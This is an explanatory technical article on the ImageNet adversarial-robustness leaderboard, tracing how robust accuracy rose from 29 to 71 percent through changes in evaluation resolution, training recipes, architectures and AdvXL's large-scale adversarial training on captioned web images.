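ImageNet photographs come in many sizes, so software resizes each one before it enters the network. Most robust models are trained and tested at 224 by 224 pixels, but many networks also accept larger inputs. Wang and colleagues list results at both 224 and 336 pixels for one of Singh and colleagues' models, a ConvNeXt-L with a "convolutional stem" (a few small filtering layers at the input).

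| Test | Radius at both sizes | Accuracy at 224 pixels | Accuracy at 336 pixels | Change in points | Radius at 336 that keeps the same average change per value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | none | 77.0 | 78.2 | +1.2 | none |
| L-infinity | 4/255 | 57.7 | 59.4 | +1.7 | 4/255 |
| L2 | 2 | 47.0 | 56.2 | +9.2 | 3 |
| L1 | 75 | 22.2 | 33.8 | +11.6 | about 169 |

The changes in the table seem to come from the test alone, because the training appears to have been identical. Wang and colleagues report the same number of training images at 224 pixels, the same attack steps and the same amount of computation for both rows, and label the second "336 eval". Singh and colleagues did not fine-tune the other models that they tested at larger sizes, and they state in their conference slides that they never train at the increased resolution.

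The L-infinity gain is surprising because the larger image should help the attacker. At 336 pixels, the image has 338,688 colour values instead of 150,528, and the attacker may still change each by up to 4/255. An attacker could take a perturbation made for the small image, enlarge it by copying values, and stay within the limit. The larger image also allows finer patterns than the small one.

The model nevertheless does better, partly because it recognises more of the unaltered photographs. Its clean accuracy rose by 1.2 points, which alone would have raised robust accuracy by about 0.9 of the 1.7 points it gained. The attack also succeeded on a slightly smaller share of the correctly labelled images, 24.0 percent instead of 25.1.

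Singh and colleagues studied these opposing effects in more detail with a smaller network, ConvNeXt-B, which also had a convolutional stem and was trained only at 224 pixels. They ran AutoAttack on the RobustBench images at several input sizes and L-infinity radii.

| Radius | 192 pixels | 224 pixels | 256 pixels | 288 pixels | 320 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 74.1 | 75.9 | 76.9 | 77.7 | 77.2 |
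| 2/255 | 64.6 | 66.9 | 67.9 | 68.6 | 68.4 |
| 4/255 | 53.0 | 56.1 | 57.3 | 57.2 | 56.6 |
| 6/255 | 41.0 | 43.8 | 44.4 | 44.5 | 43.0 |
| 8/255 | 29.5 | 30.4 | 31.0 | 29.8 | 27.9 |

At small radii, robust accuracy is higher at every image size tested above 224 pixels than at 224. At 8/255, it peaks at 256 pixels and then falls below its level at 224, because larger images help the attacker more than they raise clean accuracy. Singh and colleagues searched for the best size for eight networks, and all eight did better under attack at 256 or 288 pixels than at 224, by 0.2 to 2.2 points.

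The L2 and L1 gains in the ConvNeXt-L comparison are much less surprising, because keeping the radius fixed makes the attack weaker on a larger image. An L2 perturbation of radius 2, spread evenly, changes each colour value by 1.3 brightness steps at 224 pixels but only about 0.9 at 336. Enlarging a perturbation by a factor of 1.5 in each direction multiplies its L2 length by about 1.5, so a pattern that needed the full radius of 2 on the small image would need about 3 on the large one. Under L1, it would need 2.25 times the old radius.

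When Singh and colleagues increased the L2 radius in proportion to the width of the image, the gains in L2 accuracy became marginal. This suggests that most of the ConvNeXt-L's 9.2-point gain comes from a weaker attack. However, scaling the radius is not a neutral correction, because an attacker could take nine values from 0 to 1 with a radius of 3, compared with four with a radius of 2. Singh and colleagues conclude that L2 results at different image sizes have no simple common scale.

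These differences affect both rankings and reported margins. RobustBench ranks this ConvNeXt-L seventh, using its 224-pixel score of 57.70 percent. With 59.4 percent, the same weights would rank third. Wang and colleagues' record model finished its training on 336-pixel images. They report that it beat the previous best L2 and L1 scores, which were the ConvNeXt-L's results at 336 pixels, by 14.2 and 12.9 points. Against the ConvNeXt-L's 224-pixel results, the margins would have been 23.4 and 24.5 points.

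### Cropping, software, radius and attack

A typical ImageNet test resizes the photograph and then keeps only the centre. For a 224-pixel input, Singh and colleagues resize to 256 pixels and keep the central 224-pixel square, which removes almost a quarter of the area. For a 336-pixel input, they resize to 384 and keep the same proportion. RobustBench asks people who submit ImageNet models to specify how to prepare the images, so the procedure can differ between entries.

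Cropping can affect a leaderboard's ranking. RobustBench also ranks models on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with blur, noise and other ordinary damage. Its software mistakenly enlarged these images from 224 pixels wide to 256 and cropped them again. When the maintainers removed the extra step in May 2022, the top two models swapped places.

Croce and colleagues warn that clean accuracy can change slightly with the version of the software packages. For the WideResNet-50-2 in the table of ten models, RobustBench reports a clean accuracy of 68.46 percent and a robust accuracy of 38.14 percent. Singh and colleagues, using the same 5,000 images, report 68.82 and 38.12 percent. The clean scores differ by 18 images, which is three times the gap at the top of the leaderboard, and the robust scores differ by one. Software versions or image preparation could explain these differences.

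Changing the radius has a far larger effect. At 224 pixels, the ConvNeXt-B loses between 5 and 7 points for each additional 1/255. The radius can also change which model looks better. Liu and colleagues compared two versions of ResNet-152. The first was trained against perturbations of up to 4/255. The second had extra "feature denoising" layers and was trained against perturbations of up to 16/255. At a test radius of 4/255, the first scored 46.7 percent and the second 41.0 percent, but at 8/255 the second did better. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend plotting accuracy over a range of radii.

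Testing with PGD instead of AutoAttack also raises the score. Among the 19 adversarially trained models that Liu and colleagues tested with both, the increase ranged from 1.6 points for the two strongest, Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L, to 7.8 for the ResNet-152 with denoising layers. For some of their larger experiments, Singh and colleagues shortened AutoAttack to just its targeted attack with fewer rounds, and they estimate that the results are off by 1 to 2 points.

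Changing both the attack and the test images can shift a network's score by 4.3 points. At the same radius and image size, the Swin-L scores 63.9 percent with PGD on the ARES images and 59.56 percent with AutoAttack on the RobustBench images.

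## How did the leaderboard record rise from 29 to 60 percent?

Croce and colleagues' RobustBench tables list 30 ImageNet networks tested against L-infinity perturbations of up to 4/255. The best robust accuracy rose from 29.22 percent in 2019 to 59.68 percent for a method first posted in December 2023. The record stayed at 38.14 percent from 2020 until September 2022, then reached 59.56 percent within five months.

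Larger networks account for about a third of the 30-point rise. The rest came from longer and better training, and from newer network designs that benefit more from such training, while network size stayed roughly constant.

### The sequence of records

The oldest entry is a ResNet-50 that Engstrom and colleagues released with a software library in October 2019. Wong and colleagues added another ResNet-50 in 2020, which scored 3 points lower. They had trained it against a one-step attack so that adversarial training would take less computation. Later that year, Salman and colleagues raised the record twice, to 34.96 percent with a ResNet-50 and to 38.14 percent with the wider WideResNet-50-2. They mainly wanted to know whether robust networks are a good starting point for other image tasks. According to Singh and colleagues, Salman's team trained for 100 epochs, or passes through the training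 set, against a three-step attack.

These are all convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. A vision transformer instead cuts the image into patches and uses a mechanism called attention to combine information from different patches. Transformers were already competitive in ordinary image classification, but early studies found that adversarial training made them no more robust than convolutional networks.

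In *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022), Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal found that the usual training recipe for transformers gave poor results for XCiT, a type of vision transformer, although it worked for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. That recipe relies on heavy data augmentation (random alterations that make the training images more varied). Their own recipe kept only random cropping, flipping and colour changes. It also increased the attack radius gradually at the start of training and used strong weight decay (a penalty on large weights). After 110 epochs of training against a one-step attack, their XCiT-L12 reached 47.60 percent robust accuracy.

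Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal then reported 53.50 percent for a ViT-B/16, a standard transformer that works on patches of 16 by 16 pixels. They trained it for 300 epochs with heavy augmentation. The network never appeared in the public tables, and Singh and colleagues could not run further tests on it because its weights were unavailable.

In February 2023, Liu and colleagues posted the Swin-L that scores 59.56 percent. A Swin transformer computes attention within small windows and gradually merges patches, so later layers process the image at a coarser scale. Later that year, Singh and colleagues posted a ConvNeXt-L that scores 57.70 percent. ConvNeXt is a modernised ResNet that borrows design features from transformers.

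The current leader is another Swin-L, from the paper *MIMIR*. It uses masked image modelling, in which a network learns to fill in hidden parts of an image.

| First released | Network | Developers | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Change in listed record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | ResNet-50 | Engstrom and colleagues | 62.56 | 29.22 | first entry |
| 2020 | ResNet-50 | Wong and colleagues | 55.62 | 26.24 | none |
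| 2020 | ResNet-50 | Salman and colleagues | 64.02 | 34.96 | +5.74 |
| 2020 | WideResNet-50-2 | Salman and colleagues | 68.46 | 38.14 | +3.18 |
| September 2022 | XCiT-L12 | Debenedetti and colleagues | 73.76 | 47.60 | +9.46 |
| 2023 conference paper | ViT-B/16 | Rebuffi and colleagues | 76.62 | 53.50 | not listed |
| February 2023 | Swin-L | Liu and colleagues | 78.92 | 59.56 | +11.96 |
| 2023 | ConvNeXt-L, convolutional stem | Singh and colleagues | 77.00 | 57.70 | none |
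| December 2023 | Swin-L | *MIMIR* | 78.62 | 59.68 | +0.12 |

Clean accuracy rose by 16 points over the same period, which accounts for some of the gain. In 2019, AutoAttack succeeded on 53 percent of the images that the ResNet-50 had labelled correctly. If it succeeded as often against the latest Swin-L, that model's robust accuracy would be about 37 percent. Most of the gain comes from the fall in the attack's success rate to 24 percent.

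### The same network with different training

The three ResNet-50 entries span almost 9 points, from 26.24 to 34.96 percent. They share an architecture, so the spread must come from how their developers trained them.

In *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained a Swin-B, the next size down from Swin-L, that scores 38.30 percent on RobustBench. The Swin-B that Liu and colleagues released a few months later scores 56.16 percent, almost 18 points more. A third Swin-B, by Mao and colleagues from the EasyRobust software toolkit, falls between the two. It is not in the model tables, but Singh and colleagues tested it on the same images.

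Singh and colleagues estimate the computing cost of adversarial training by counting how often each training image goes through the network, forwards and backwards:

passes per image = epochs × (attack steps + 1)

The extra pass is the one that updates the weights.

| Swin-B trained by | Epochs | Attack steps | Passes per image | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mo and colleagues | 10 | 5 | 60 | 74.66 | 38.30 |
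| Mao and colleagues | 90 | 3 | 360 | 74.76 | 48.10 |
| Liu and colleagues | 300 | 3 | 1,200 | 76.16 | 56.16 |

The three networks have almost the same clean accuracy and differ mainly in how often the attack succeeds on images they had labelled correctly. It succeeds on 49 percent of those images for the first network, 36 percent for the second and 26 percent for the third.

The clearest difference is the length of training. Mo and colleagues write that they stopped after 10 epochs to save time, while Liu and colleagues trained for 300. The strength of the training attack cannot explain the difference in results, because Mo and colleagues used the most attack steps.

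The two recipes also differ in several other ways:

- **Initial weights.** Mo and colleagues started from a network that already classified ordinary ImageNet photographs well. Liu and colleagues started this Swin-B from random weights.
- **Optimiser.** Mo and colleagues recommend stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which applies one step size to all weights. Liu and colleagues used AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight.
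- **Augmentation.** Mo and colleagues blended training images and pasted parts of one into another. Liu and colleagues also blended images, and added random colour changes, geometric distortions and erased rectangles.
- **Averaging.** Liu and colleagues kept a running average of the network's weights during training and used it as the final model.

Mo and colleagues also added two techniques of their own, which drop parts of the network's gradient or of the perturbation early in training. In their tests, these raised the Swin-B's robust accuracy by only 0.7 points.

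No experiment changes one recipe into the other one step at a time, so the 18 points cannot be divided exactly among these differences. Results for another network, ViT-B, suggest that compute alone does not explain the gain. Singh and colleagues' ViT-B reached 50.02 percent with 150 passes per image, while Mao and colleagues' reached 43.02 percent with 360. Mo and colleagues' ViT-B, trained with 60 passes, scores 34.40 percent.

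Mo and colleagues developed their recipe on two smaller datasets, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Doubling the training from 40 to 80 epochs did not help there, and SGD usually beat AdamW. On Imagenette, their best Swin-B trained with SGD had a robust accuracy of 74.6 percent, against 72.4 percent for the best with AdamW. On the full ImageNet, Singh and colleagues found that longer training helped all six networks they tested. They used AdamW throughout, as Liu and colleagues did for their transformers and ConvNeXts. Neither group compared the two optimisers on ImageNet with everything else held constant, so the effect of that choice there is unknown.

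The short training also made the architecture look less promising than it was. Mo and colleagues presented their Swin-B as a new record because it scored 38.61 percent in their own test, compared with 38.14 percent for Salman and colleagues' WideResNet-50-2. On RobustBench, Swin-B leads the older network by eight images out of 5,000. Debenedetti and colleagues had posted their 47.60 percent result a month before Mo and colleagues' paper.

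### What each change in training contributed

Singh and colleagues measured the effect of several changes by adding them one after another. They began with random initial weights, random cropping as the only augmentation, and 50 epochs of training against a two-step attack. They then replaced the random weights with those of an ordinarily trained network, added heavy augmentation, and finally extended training to 300 epochs. The table shows robust accuracy at L-infinity 4/255 for two small networks, each with its standard input layer and with a convolutional stem.

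| Training | ConvNeXt-T | ConvNeXt-T with stem | ViT-S | ViT-S with stem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic recipe | 37.1 | 37.6 | 31.8 | 34.4 |
| Ordinarily trained initial weights | 41.6 | 42.2 | 39.1 | 44.3 |
| Heavy augmentation as well | 46.5 | 47.5 | 39.2 | 44.0 |
| 300 epochs instead of 50 | 48.6 | 49.5 | 44.0 | 48.1 |

The three changes together add between 11 and 14 points, without changing the networks or the photographs they learn from.

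**Better initial weights** improved every network by 4.5 to 9.9 points. Adversarial training is a hard optimisation problem, and some runs fail completely. Mo and colleagues found that a ViT-B ended up at 10 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, the same as guessing among ten classes, unless they capped the size of the gradient used to update its weights. Starting with a network that already recognises the photographs avoids some of the early difficulty.

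Singh and colleagues started from weights trained on ImageNet-1K itself, so the gain did not require more data. Starting instead from weights trained on ImageNet-21K, which has 14 million images in about 21,000 classes, changed robust accuracy by at most 0.4 points in either direction.

In 50 epochs of training, heavy augmentation added about 5 points for ConvNeXt-T and almost nothing for ViT-S. Its effect also depends on the initial weights. Singh and colleagues failed to train a ConvNeXt with heavy augmentation from random weights, a problem Debenedetti and colleagues had already reported. This dependence helps explain why the light recipe worked best in 2022 and heavier ones worked better a few months later. Rebuffi and colleagues avoided the problem by training for 300 epochs, which let them raise the learning rate more gradually at the start.

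Longer training added about 2 points for ConvNeXt-T and 4 to 5 for ViT-S. Singh and colleagues attribute the larger gain to the heavy augmentation, which makes the task harder and means that models need more epochs to benefit from it, especially transformers.

Each row builds on the one before, so the gain from each change depends on the order of the changes. Heavy augmentation would look harmful if it were the first change.

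Liu and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a Swin-S, a smaller Swin transformer, and traced most of its improvement to one form of augmentation. Mixup blends two training images xᵢ and xⱼ, and their labels in the same proportion:

x̃ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ

ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

If λ is 0.7, for example, the network trains on an image that is 70 percent cat and 30 percent bus, and learns to assign those probabilities to the two classes. Liu and colleagues attribute the benefit to reduced overfitting. In adversarial training, a network easily learns to resist perturbations of its training images without becoming robust on new ones, and blending makes the training images more varied.

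They tested each version on their 1,000 images with AutoAttack:

| Swin-S recipe | Robust accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None of the additions | 48.7 | |
| RandAugment (random distortions and contrast changes) | 49.7 | +1.0 |
| Mixup as well | 54.9 | +5.2 |
| Label smoothing as well | 55.4 | +0.5 |
| Weight averaging as well | 55.6 | +0.2 |

Mixup's gain of 52 images is too large to be explained by the choice of test images. The other three changes gained between two and ten images each, and differences that small could easily be chance. Singh and colleagues' results also suggest that the smaller additions matter little. They saw almost no effect from weight averaging. Changing the amount of label smoothing, which trains the network to be slightly less than certain of the correct class, moved their scores by at most 0.2 points.

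Too much weight decay can greatly reduce robust accuracy. Singh and colleagues found that raising it to ten times their usual value cut the robust accuracy of a ConvNeXt-T with a convolutional stem from 47.5 to 27.5 percent, although lowering it to a tenth of the usual value made almost no difference. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, any weight decay slightly lowered the score.

Stronger attacks during training contributed little. For ConvNeXt-T, going from one attack step to two raised robust accuracy by 1.1 points in a 50-epoch run, and going from two to three added 0.7 points in a 300-epoch run. For the larger ConvNeXt-B, going from two to three added only 0.14 points. The one-step attack used to train XCiT-L12 therefore probably explains little of its 12-point deficit to Swin-L.

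Better initial weights can also greatly reduce the amount of adversarial training needed. Singh and colleagues trained a ConvNeXt-B with its standard input layer for 50 epochs, or 150 passes per image, and reached 54.34 percent. Liu and colleagues' version of the same network used 1,200 passes, eight times as many, and scored 55.82 percent, about 1.5 points higher. This comparison leaves out the ordinary training that produced the initial weights for Singh and colleagues' network.

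### Architecture and size

The table compares networks of similar size to show how much of the rise did not depend on making them larger. ResNet-50 has about 25 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and the other networks have between 25 and 29 million.

| Year | Network | Trained by | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | ResNet-50 | Engstrom and colleagues | 29.22 |
| 2020 | ResNet-50 | Salman and colleagues | 34.96 |
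| 2022 | XCiT-S12 | Debenedetti and colleagues | 41.78 |
| 2023 | ConvNeXt-T with convolutional stem | Singh and colleagues | 49.46 |

Robust accuracy in this size class rose by 20 points, two thirds as much as the overall record. The newest of these small networks needs slightly more computation per image than a ResNet-50, and it beats the XCiT-L12, which held the record in 2022 and has almost four times as many parameters.

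The effects of architecture and training are harder to separate within those 20 points. With Singh and colleagues' basic training recipe, ConvNeXt-T scored 37.1 percent, only about 2 points more than Salman and colleagues' ResNet-50, though it was trained on each image less than half as many times. ViT-S scored 3 points less than the ResNet-50. The newer designs clearly outperformed the ResNet-50 only with better training.

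The older design may not benefit as much from that training. Liu and colleagues considered some of their methods unsuitable for ResNets, so they trained their own ResNet-50 with SGD for 95 epochs, but otherwise kept the settings they used for transformers. It scored 34.1 percent on their 1,000 images, compared with 36.9 percent for Salman and colleagues' network. Their WideResNet-50-2 also scored lower than Salman and colleagues' version. The best WideResNet-50-2 on RobustBench, from 2024, reaches 40.60 percent, only 2.5 points above the 2020 score.

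Convolutional networks can be about as robust as transformers. RobArch-S, a redesigned convolutional network with 26 million parameters, scores 44.12 percent after 110 epochs of training against a three-step attack. That is about 9 points more than Salman and colleagues' ResNet-50, which was trained for almost as long against the same number of steps, though RobArch-S needs about 50 percent more computation per image. Liu and colleagues trained both a transformer, Swin-B, and a convolutional network, ConvNeXt-B, and their scores differ by 17 images out of 5,000. Liu and colleagues conclude that attention is not essential, and they credit features that the modern designs share, such as dividing the input into patches, using larger filters, and having fewer activation and normalisation layers.

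The standard ConvNeXt begins by cutting the image into separate patches of 4 by 4 pixels. In ConvNeXt-T, Singh and colleagues replaced this step with a convolutional stem, which has two layers of overlapping 3 by 3 filters that each halve the width and height. The change added 0.1 percent to the number of parameters and, with the full recipe, raised robust accuracy by 0.9 points. A similar change to ViT-S raised it by 4.1 points.

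Larger networks account for the other third of the rise. Larger versions of a network usually did better under the same training recipe. The accuracy of Debenedetti and colleagues' XCiT rose from 41.78 to 45.24 and then 47.60 percent as it grew from 26 to 46 to 104 million parameters. Going from the "base" to the "large" size, which roughly doubles the number of parameters, added 2.7 points for Liu and colleagues' ConvNeXt and 3.4 for their Swin.

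Liu and colleagues' Swin-B is smaller than XCiT-L12 but scores 8.6 points higher, which accounts for most of the 12-point jump of February 2023. Moving to Swin-L added the remaining 3.4 points.

That last step may have involved more than size. Liu and colleagues write that starting from ImageNet-21K weights let them reach record robustness with a larger model without a huge amount of computation, which suggests that their Swin-L began from such weights. Papers also disagree about how long it was trained. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* gives 300 epochs for this Swin-L, whereas *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) gives 100 for Liu and colleagues' Swin transformer recipe. Liu and colleagues specify 300 epochs for networks without pre-trained weights. They found that a Swin-B reached 57.4 percent robust accuracy after 100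 epochs from ImageNet-21K weights and 57.3 percent when trained from scratch, so the additional photographs probably contributed little to the record beyond saving time.

### The standstill after February 2023

The listed record has gained only 0.12 points since Liu and colleagues' Swin-L. *MIMIR*'s Swin-B scores slightly lower than theirs, at 55.90 percent against 56.16. Together, the Swin-B and Swin-L scores give no clear sign that *MIMIR*'s training method produces more robust networks than the older recipe. Liu and colleagues had also tried initializing a Swin-B with weights from masked image modelling, and measured 55.9 percent with them and 57.3 percent without. They used ordinary rather than adversarial pre-training, so their result does not test *MIMIR*'s method.

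The entries ranked second to sixth are Liu and colleagues' Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L and three later models built on one or the other. Two of these later models add MeanSparse to an already trained network, and the third, MixedNUTS, pairs the Swin-L with a second network to improve clean accuracy. None of the three has a higher robust accuracy than the original Swin-L.

Other networks from 2024 scored well below the record. The Swin-L from *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, published in September of that year, reaches 53.82 percent. That paper still called Liu and colleagues' work the state of the art and judged its own method against it. In July 2026, the newest ImageNet entry under the L-infinity norm still dated from 2024. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, published in November 2026, still used four of Liu and colleagues' models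 to generate its test images.

The amount of computing that training requires is a plausible reason for the standstill. Liu and colleagues' Swin-B recipe makes 1,200 passes through the network for each of 1.28 million training images, or about 1.5 billion in total, and a Swin-L is more than twice as large. Singh and colleagues used about 20,000 hours of computing on A100 graphics cards for their whole study, and they say they did not have the budget to test Swin transformers as well.

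Wang and colleagues used AdvXL, a method for adversarial training at a much larger scale, to train a network that reached 71.0 percent robust accuracy. That network is not listed on the leaderboard, so the standstill there is not evidence of a ceiling near 60 percent.

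## What took the record from 60 to 71 percent?

Most of the gain came from running adversarial training on far more images. In January 2024, Wang and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Cruz, posted AdvXL, a way to do adversarial training with less compute, and applied it to more than a billion captioned pictures from the web. Their largest network has a clean accuracy of 83.9 percent and a robust accuracy of 71.0 percent. They measured robust accuracy as RobustBench does, with AutoAttack at L-infinity 4/255 on 5,000 validation images. The network also set records under the L2 and L1 norms.

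The model that reached 71 percent is a ViT-g/14, a plain vision transformer that works on patches of 14 by 14 pixels. It has 1.013 billion parameters, about five times as many as Liu and colleagues' Swin-L, which had held the record at 59.56 percent.

Better recognition of unaltered photographs explains about a third of the 11.4-point gain. If AutoAttack had succeeded against the new network as often as against the Swin-L, robust accuracy would have risen only to about 63 percent. The rest comes from AutoAttack succeeding on 15.4 percent of the images that the new network labels correctly, compared with 24.5 percent for the Swin-L.

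### Small images first, full-size images last

The compute needed for adversarial training depends on the number of images, the number of passes each one makes through the network, and the compute per pass. AdvXL reduces the last two for most of the training, which frees compute for many more images.

The compute a vision transformer needs for one pass rises roughly in proportion to the number of patches. An image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 16 × 16 = 256 patches of 14 by 14 pixels, and an image of 84 by 84 pixels contains 6 × 6 = 36, so a pass with the smaller image takes about a seventh of the compute. The record network went through three stages.

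| Stage | Training images | Images processed | Width in pixels | Patches per image | Attack steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | DataComp-1B | 5.12 billion | 84 | 36 | 2 |
| Fine-tuning | ImageNet-1K | 38.4 million | 224 | 256 | 3 |
| Final stage | ImageNet-1K | 6.4 million | 336 | 576 | 3 |

DataComp-1B contains about 1.3 billion captioned images, so the network processed each about four times. The fine-tuning amounts to 30 passes through ImageNet-1K and the final stage to 5. Pre-training accounts for 99 percent of the images the network processed.

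Wang and colleagues use a slightly different default recipe for smaller networks, with 112-pixel images and a single attack step in pre-training.

### Captions in place of labels

Ordinary adversarial training needs a label for every image, because the attack raises the loss on the correct label. Web pictures come with captions instead, such as "A fox standing on a rock in the woods". AdvXL uses part of CLIP to turn these captions into training targets.

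CLIP consists of two networks. An image encoder converts a picture into a list of numbers, or vector, and a text encoder converts a caption into a vector of the same length. Training brings the vectors of a picture and its own caption closer together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart. Wang and colleagues took a text encoder that had already learned to do this and froze it, so that its weights no longer changed. They then trained only the image encoder, in three steps for each batch of n pictures:

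1. The text encoder converts the captions into vectors t₁ to tₙ.
2. The attack perturbs each picture, within the permitted radius, to make its vector vᵢ a worse match for its own caption than for the others in the batch.
3. The trainer adjusts the image encoder so that the perturbed picture matches its own caption better.

The loss that the attack raises and the trainer lowers is

L = −(1/2n) · Σᵢ [ log( exp(tᵢ·vᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(tᵢ·vⱼ/τ) ) + log( exp(vᵢ·tᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(vᵢ·tⱼ/τ) ) ]

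The first term is the loss for picking the right picture for a caption. The second is the loss for picking the right caption for a picture, which is the cross-entropy loss from ordinary classification with the captions in the batch as the classes. Training also adjusts the number τ, which controls how much small differences in similarity count.

Suppose a batch has three captions, τ is 0.05, and a picture has a similarity of 0.30 to its own caption and 0.20 and 0.10 to the other two. Its own caption then gets a probability of 87 percent. If an attack lowers the first similarity to 0.20 and raises the second to 0.28, that probability falls to 16 percent, which is an error for training to correct.

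The size of the text encoder makes almost no difference. With three sizes of encoder, the same image network reached 62.2, 62.2 and 62.3 percent robust accuracy.

### What the shortcuts cost

Wang and colleagues tested their shortcuts on a ViT-B/16, a much smaller transformer, using only ImageNet-1K. They measured robust accuracy with 20 rounds of PGD instead of AutoAttack. After pre-training, they fine-tuned every network in the table the same way on full-size images.

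| Input during pre-training | Relative compute | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 pixels | 1 | 75.5 | 54.5 |
| 160 pixels | 0.5 | 74.7 | 53.9 |
| 112 pixels | 0.25 | 73.0 | 52.5 |
| 96 pixels | 0.18 | 70.0 | 49.9 |
| 224 pixels, one block covering a quarter of the patches | 0.25 | 70.6 | 49.3 |
| 224 pixels, a random quarter of the patches | 0.25 | 67.3 | 46.5 |

Shrinking the images to 112 pixels cuts compute by three quarters and lowers robust accuracy by 2.0 points. Discarding three quarters of the patches saves as much compute but lowers robust accuracy by 5.2 or 8.0 points, depending on which patches remain. Wang and colleagues suggest that shrinking works better because it loses the least information.

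The record network was pre-trained at a harsher setting than 112 pixels. Its 84-pixel images contain 36 patches, as many as the ViT-B/16 gets from a 96-pixel image, and the small network lost 4.6 points at 96 pixels. A larger network with far more training may lose less, but Wang and colleagues give no result for the same network pre-trained on larger images.

Using weaker attacks during pre-training did not lower the final robust accuracy in this test. It was 52.5, 52.6 and 52.5 percent with one, two and three attack steps, although three steps need twice as much compute as one. The number of steps matters more in fine-tuning, where going from one to three raised robust accuracy from 50.6 to 52.5 percent and lowered clean accuracy from 75.0 to 73.0 percent.

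Fine-tuning raised the robust accuracy of the network trained on 112-pixel images by 13.2 points, from 39.3 to 52.5 percent. Wang and colleagues report that spending the same compute on longer pre-training instead gave much worse results.

When trained on the same amount of data, AdvXL is no better than earlier recipes. Its ViT-B/16 scored 52.5 percent under PGD, while the ViT-B/16 by Rebuffi and colleagues scored 53.5 percent under AutoAttack, a harder test. AdvXL's advantage is that it needs less compute, which allows training on a much larger scale.

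### More data, longer training and larger networks

The next table shows Wang and colleagues' results as they scaled up. ViT-B, ViT-L and ViT-H are transformers of increasing size. LAION-400M is a set of 400 million captioned web images. They gave every network the same amount of fine-tuning on ImageNet-1K at 224 pixels, without the final 336-pixel stage. One unit of compute is 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations.

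| Network | Pre-training data | Images processed in pre-training | Width in pixels | Compute | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-1K | 256 million | 112 | 0.5 | 73.0 | 52.5 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-1K | 256 million | 112 | 1.7 | 74.8 | 54.7 |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-1K | 256 million | 112 | 5.7 | 76.5 | 54.9 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 256 million | 112 | 1.7 | 75.8 | 56.1 |
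| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 112 | 3.4 | 77.2 | 58.3 |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 84 | 8.1 | 79.0 | 60.5 |
| ViT-L/16 | LAION-400M | 2.56 billion | 112 | 8.8 | 80.5 | 62.2 |
| ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B | 5.12 billion | 84 | 38.6 | 83.3 | 68.2 |

These figures come from the conference version of the paper. The January preprint gave 53.0, 55.0 and 54.8 percent for the first three networks.

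On ImageNet-1K, replacing ViT-B with the larger ViT-L added 2.2 points, but the still larger ViT-H brought no clear gain over ViT-L and needed more than three times as much compute. ViT-H scored 0.2 points higher than ViT-L in the conference version and 0.2 points lower in the preprint, so the difference is too small to interpret.

Data and training time each helped. ViT-L gained 1.4 points when it switched from ImageNet-1K to the more varied pictures of ImageNet-21K, with no change in the length of training. Tripling the pre-training on those pictures added another 2.2 points. Wang and colleagues had found diminishing returns from longer training on ImageNet-1K, so the extra training seems to have helped because there were more pictures to learn from.

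ViT-H beat ViT-L by 2.2 points with ImageNet-21K and the longer schedule. Wang and colleagues conclude that larger networks need larger training sets. The evidence is consistent with this, but besides being larger, ViT-H used smaller patches, two attack steps instead of one in pre-training and, on ImageNet-21K, smaller images.

The largest gains are the hardest to attribute to any one change. Robust accuracy rose by 6.0 points from the ViT-L trained on LAION-400M to the ViT-H trained on DataComp-1B, but the network, dataset, number of images, image size and attack all changed at once.

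A better comparison is between the two ViT-H networks trained on 84-pixel images. They have the same architecture and were attacked with the same number of steps, so network size doesn't explain the 7.7-point gap between them. That gap is about half of the 15.7-point rise from the top of the table to the bottom. The second network trained on web pictures, learned from captions instead of labels, and processed 6.5 times as many images. To separate these effects, someone would have to train a ViT-H on DataComp-1B for only 789 million images, or on ImageNet-21K for 5.12 billion.

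The final step, moving from ViT-H to the larger ViT-g, added 1.2 points. After the 336-pixel stage, ViT-H scored 69.8 percent under AutoAttack and ViT-g scored 71.0 percent, but ViT-g took 60 percent more compute. Both had a clean accuracy of 83.9 percent.

### Why a plain transformer?

The record went to an older and simpler design than the Swin transformers and ConvNeXts that led RobustBench before AdvXL. Shrinking the images ruled out Swin, because a 112-pixel image leaves a grid of only 3 by 3 patches in a Swin's last stage, smaller than its 7 by 7 attention windows. Wang and colleagues could not train a Swin effectively without redesigning it.

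ConvNeXt did better than ViT at small scale but worse at large scale. On ImageNet-1K, ConvNeXt-B scored 54.2 percent under PGD and ViT-B scored 52.5 percent. With LAION-400M, ConvNeXt-L scored 58.5 percent and ViT-L scored 62.2 percent.

The ConvNeXt-L result also makes the benefit of web data less clear. Liu and colleagues' ConvNeXt-L, which trained with full-size images, scores 58.48 percent under AutoAttack, so it would score higher under PGD. For this architecture, hundreds of millions of extra pictures did not make up for whatever accuracy was lost to AdvXL's shortcuts. This may be because convolutional networks perform worse when trained on small images, but Wang and colleagues did not test that explanation.

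### The computing bill

Wang and colleagues estimate that training the record network took 63.4 units of compute, about 12 times the 5.3 units for Liu and colleagues' Swin-L. In the preprint, the Swin-L figure was 4.0 units, which made the ratio almost 16. Counting four passes per image instead of three would explain the change, and four is the correct count for a three-step attack.

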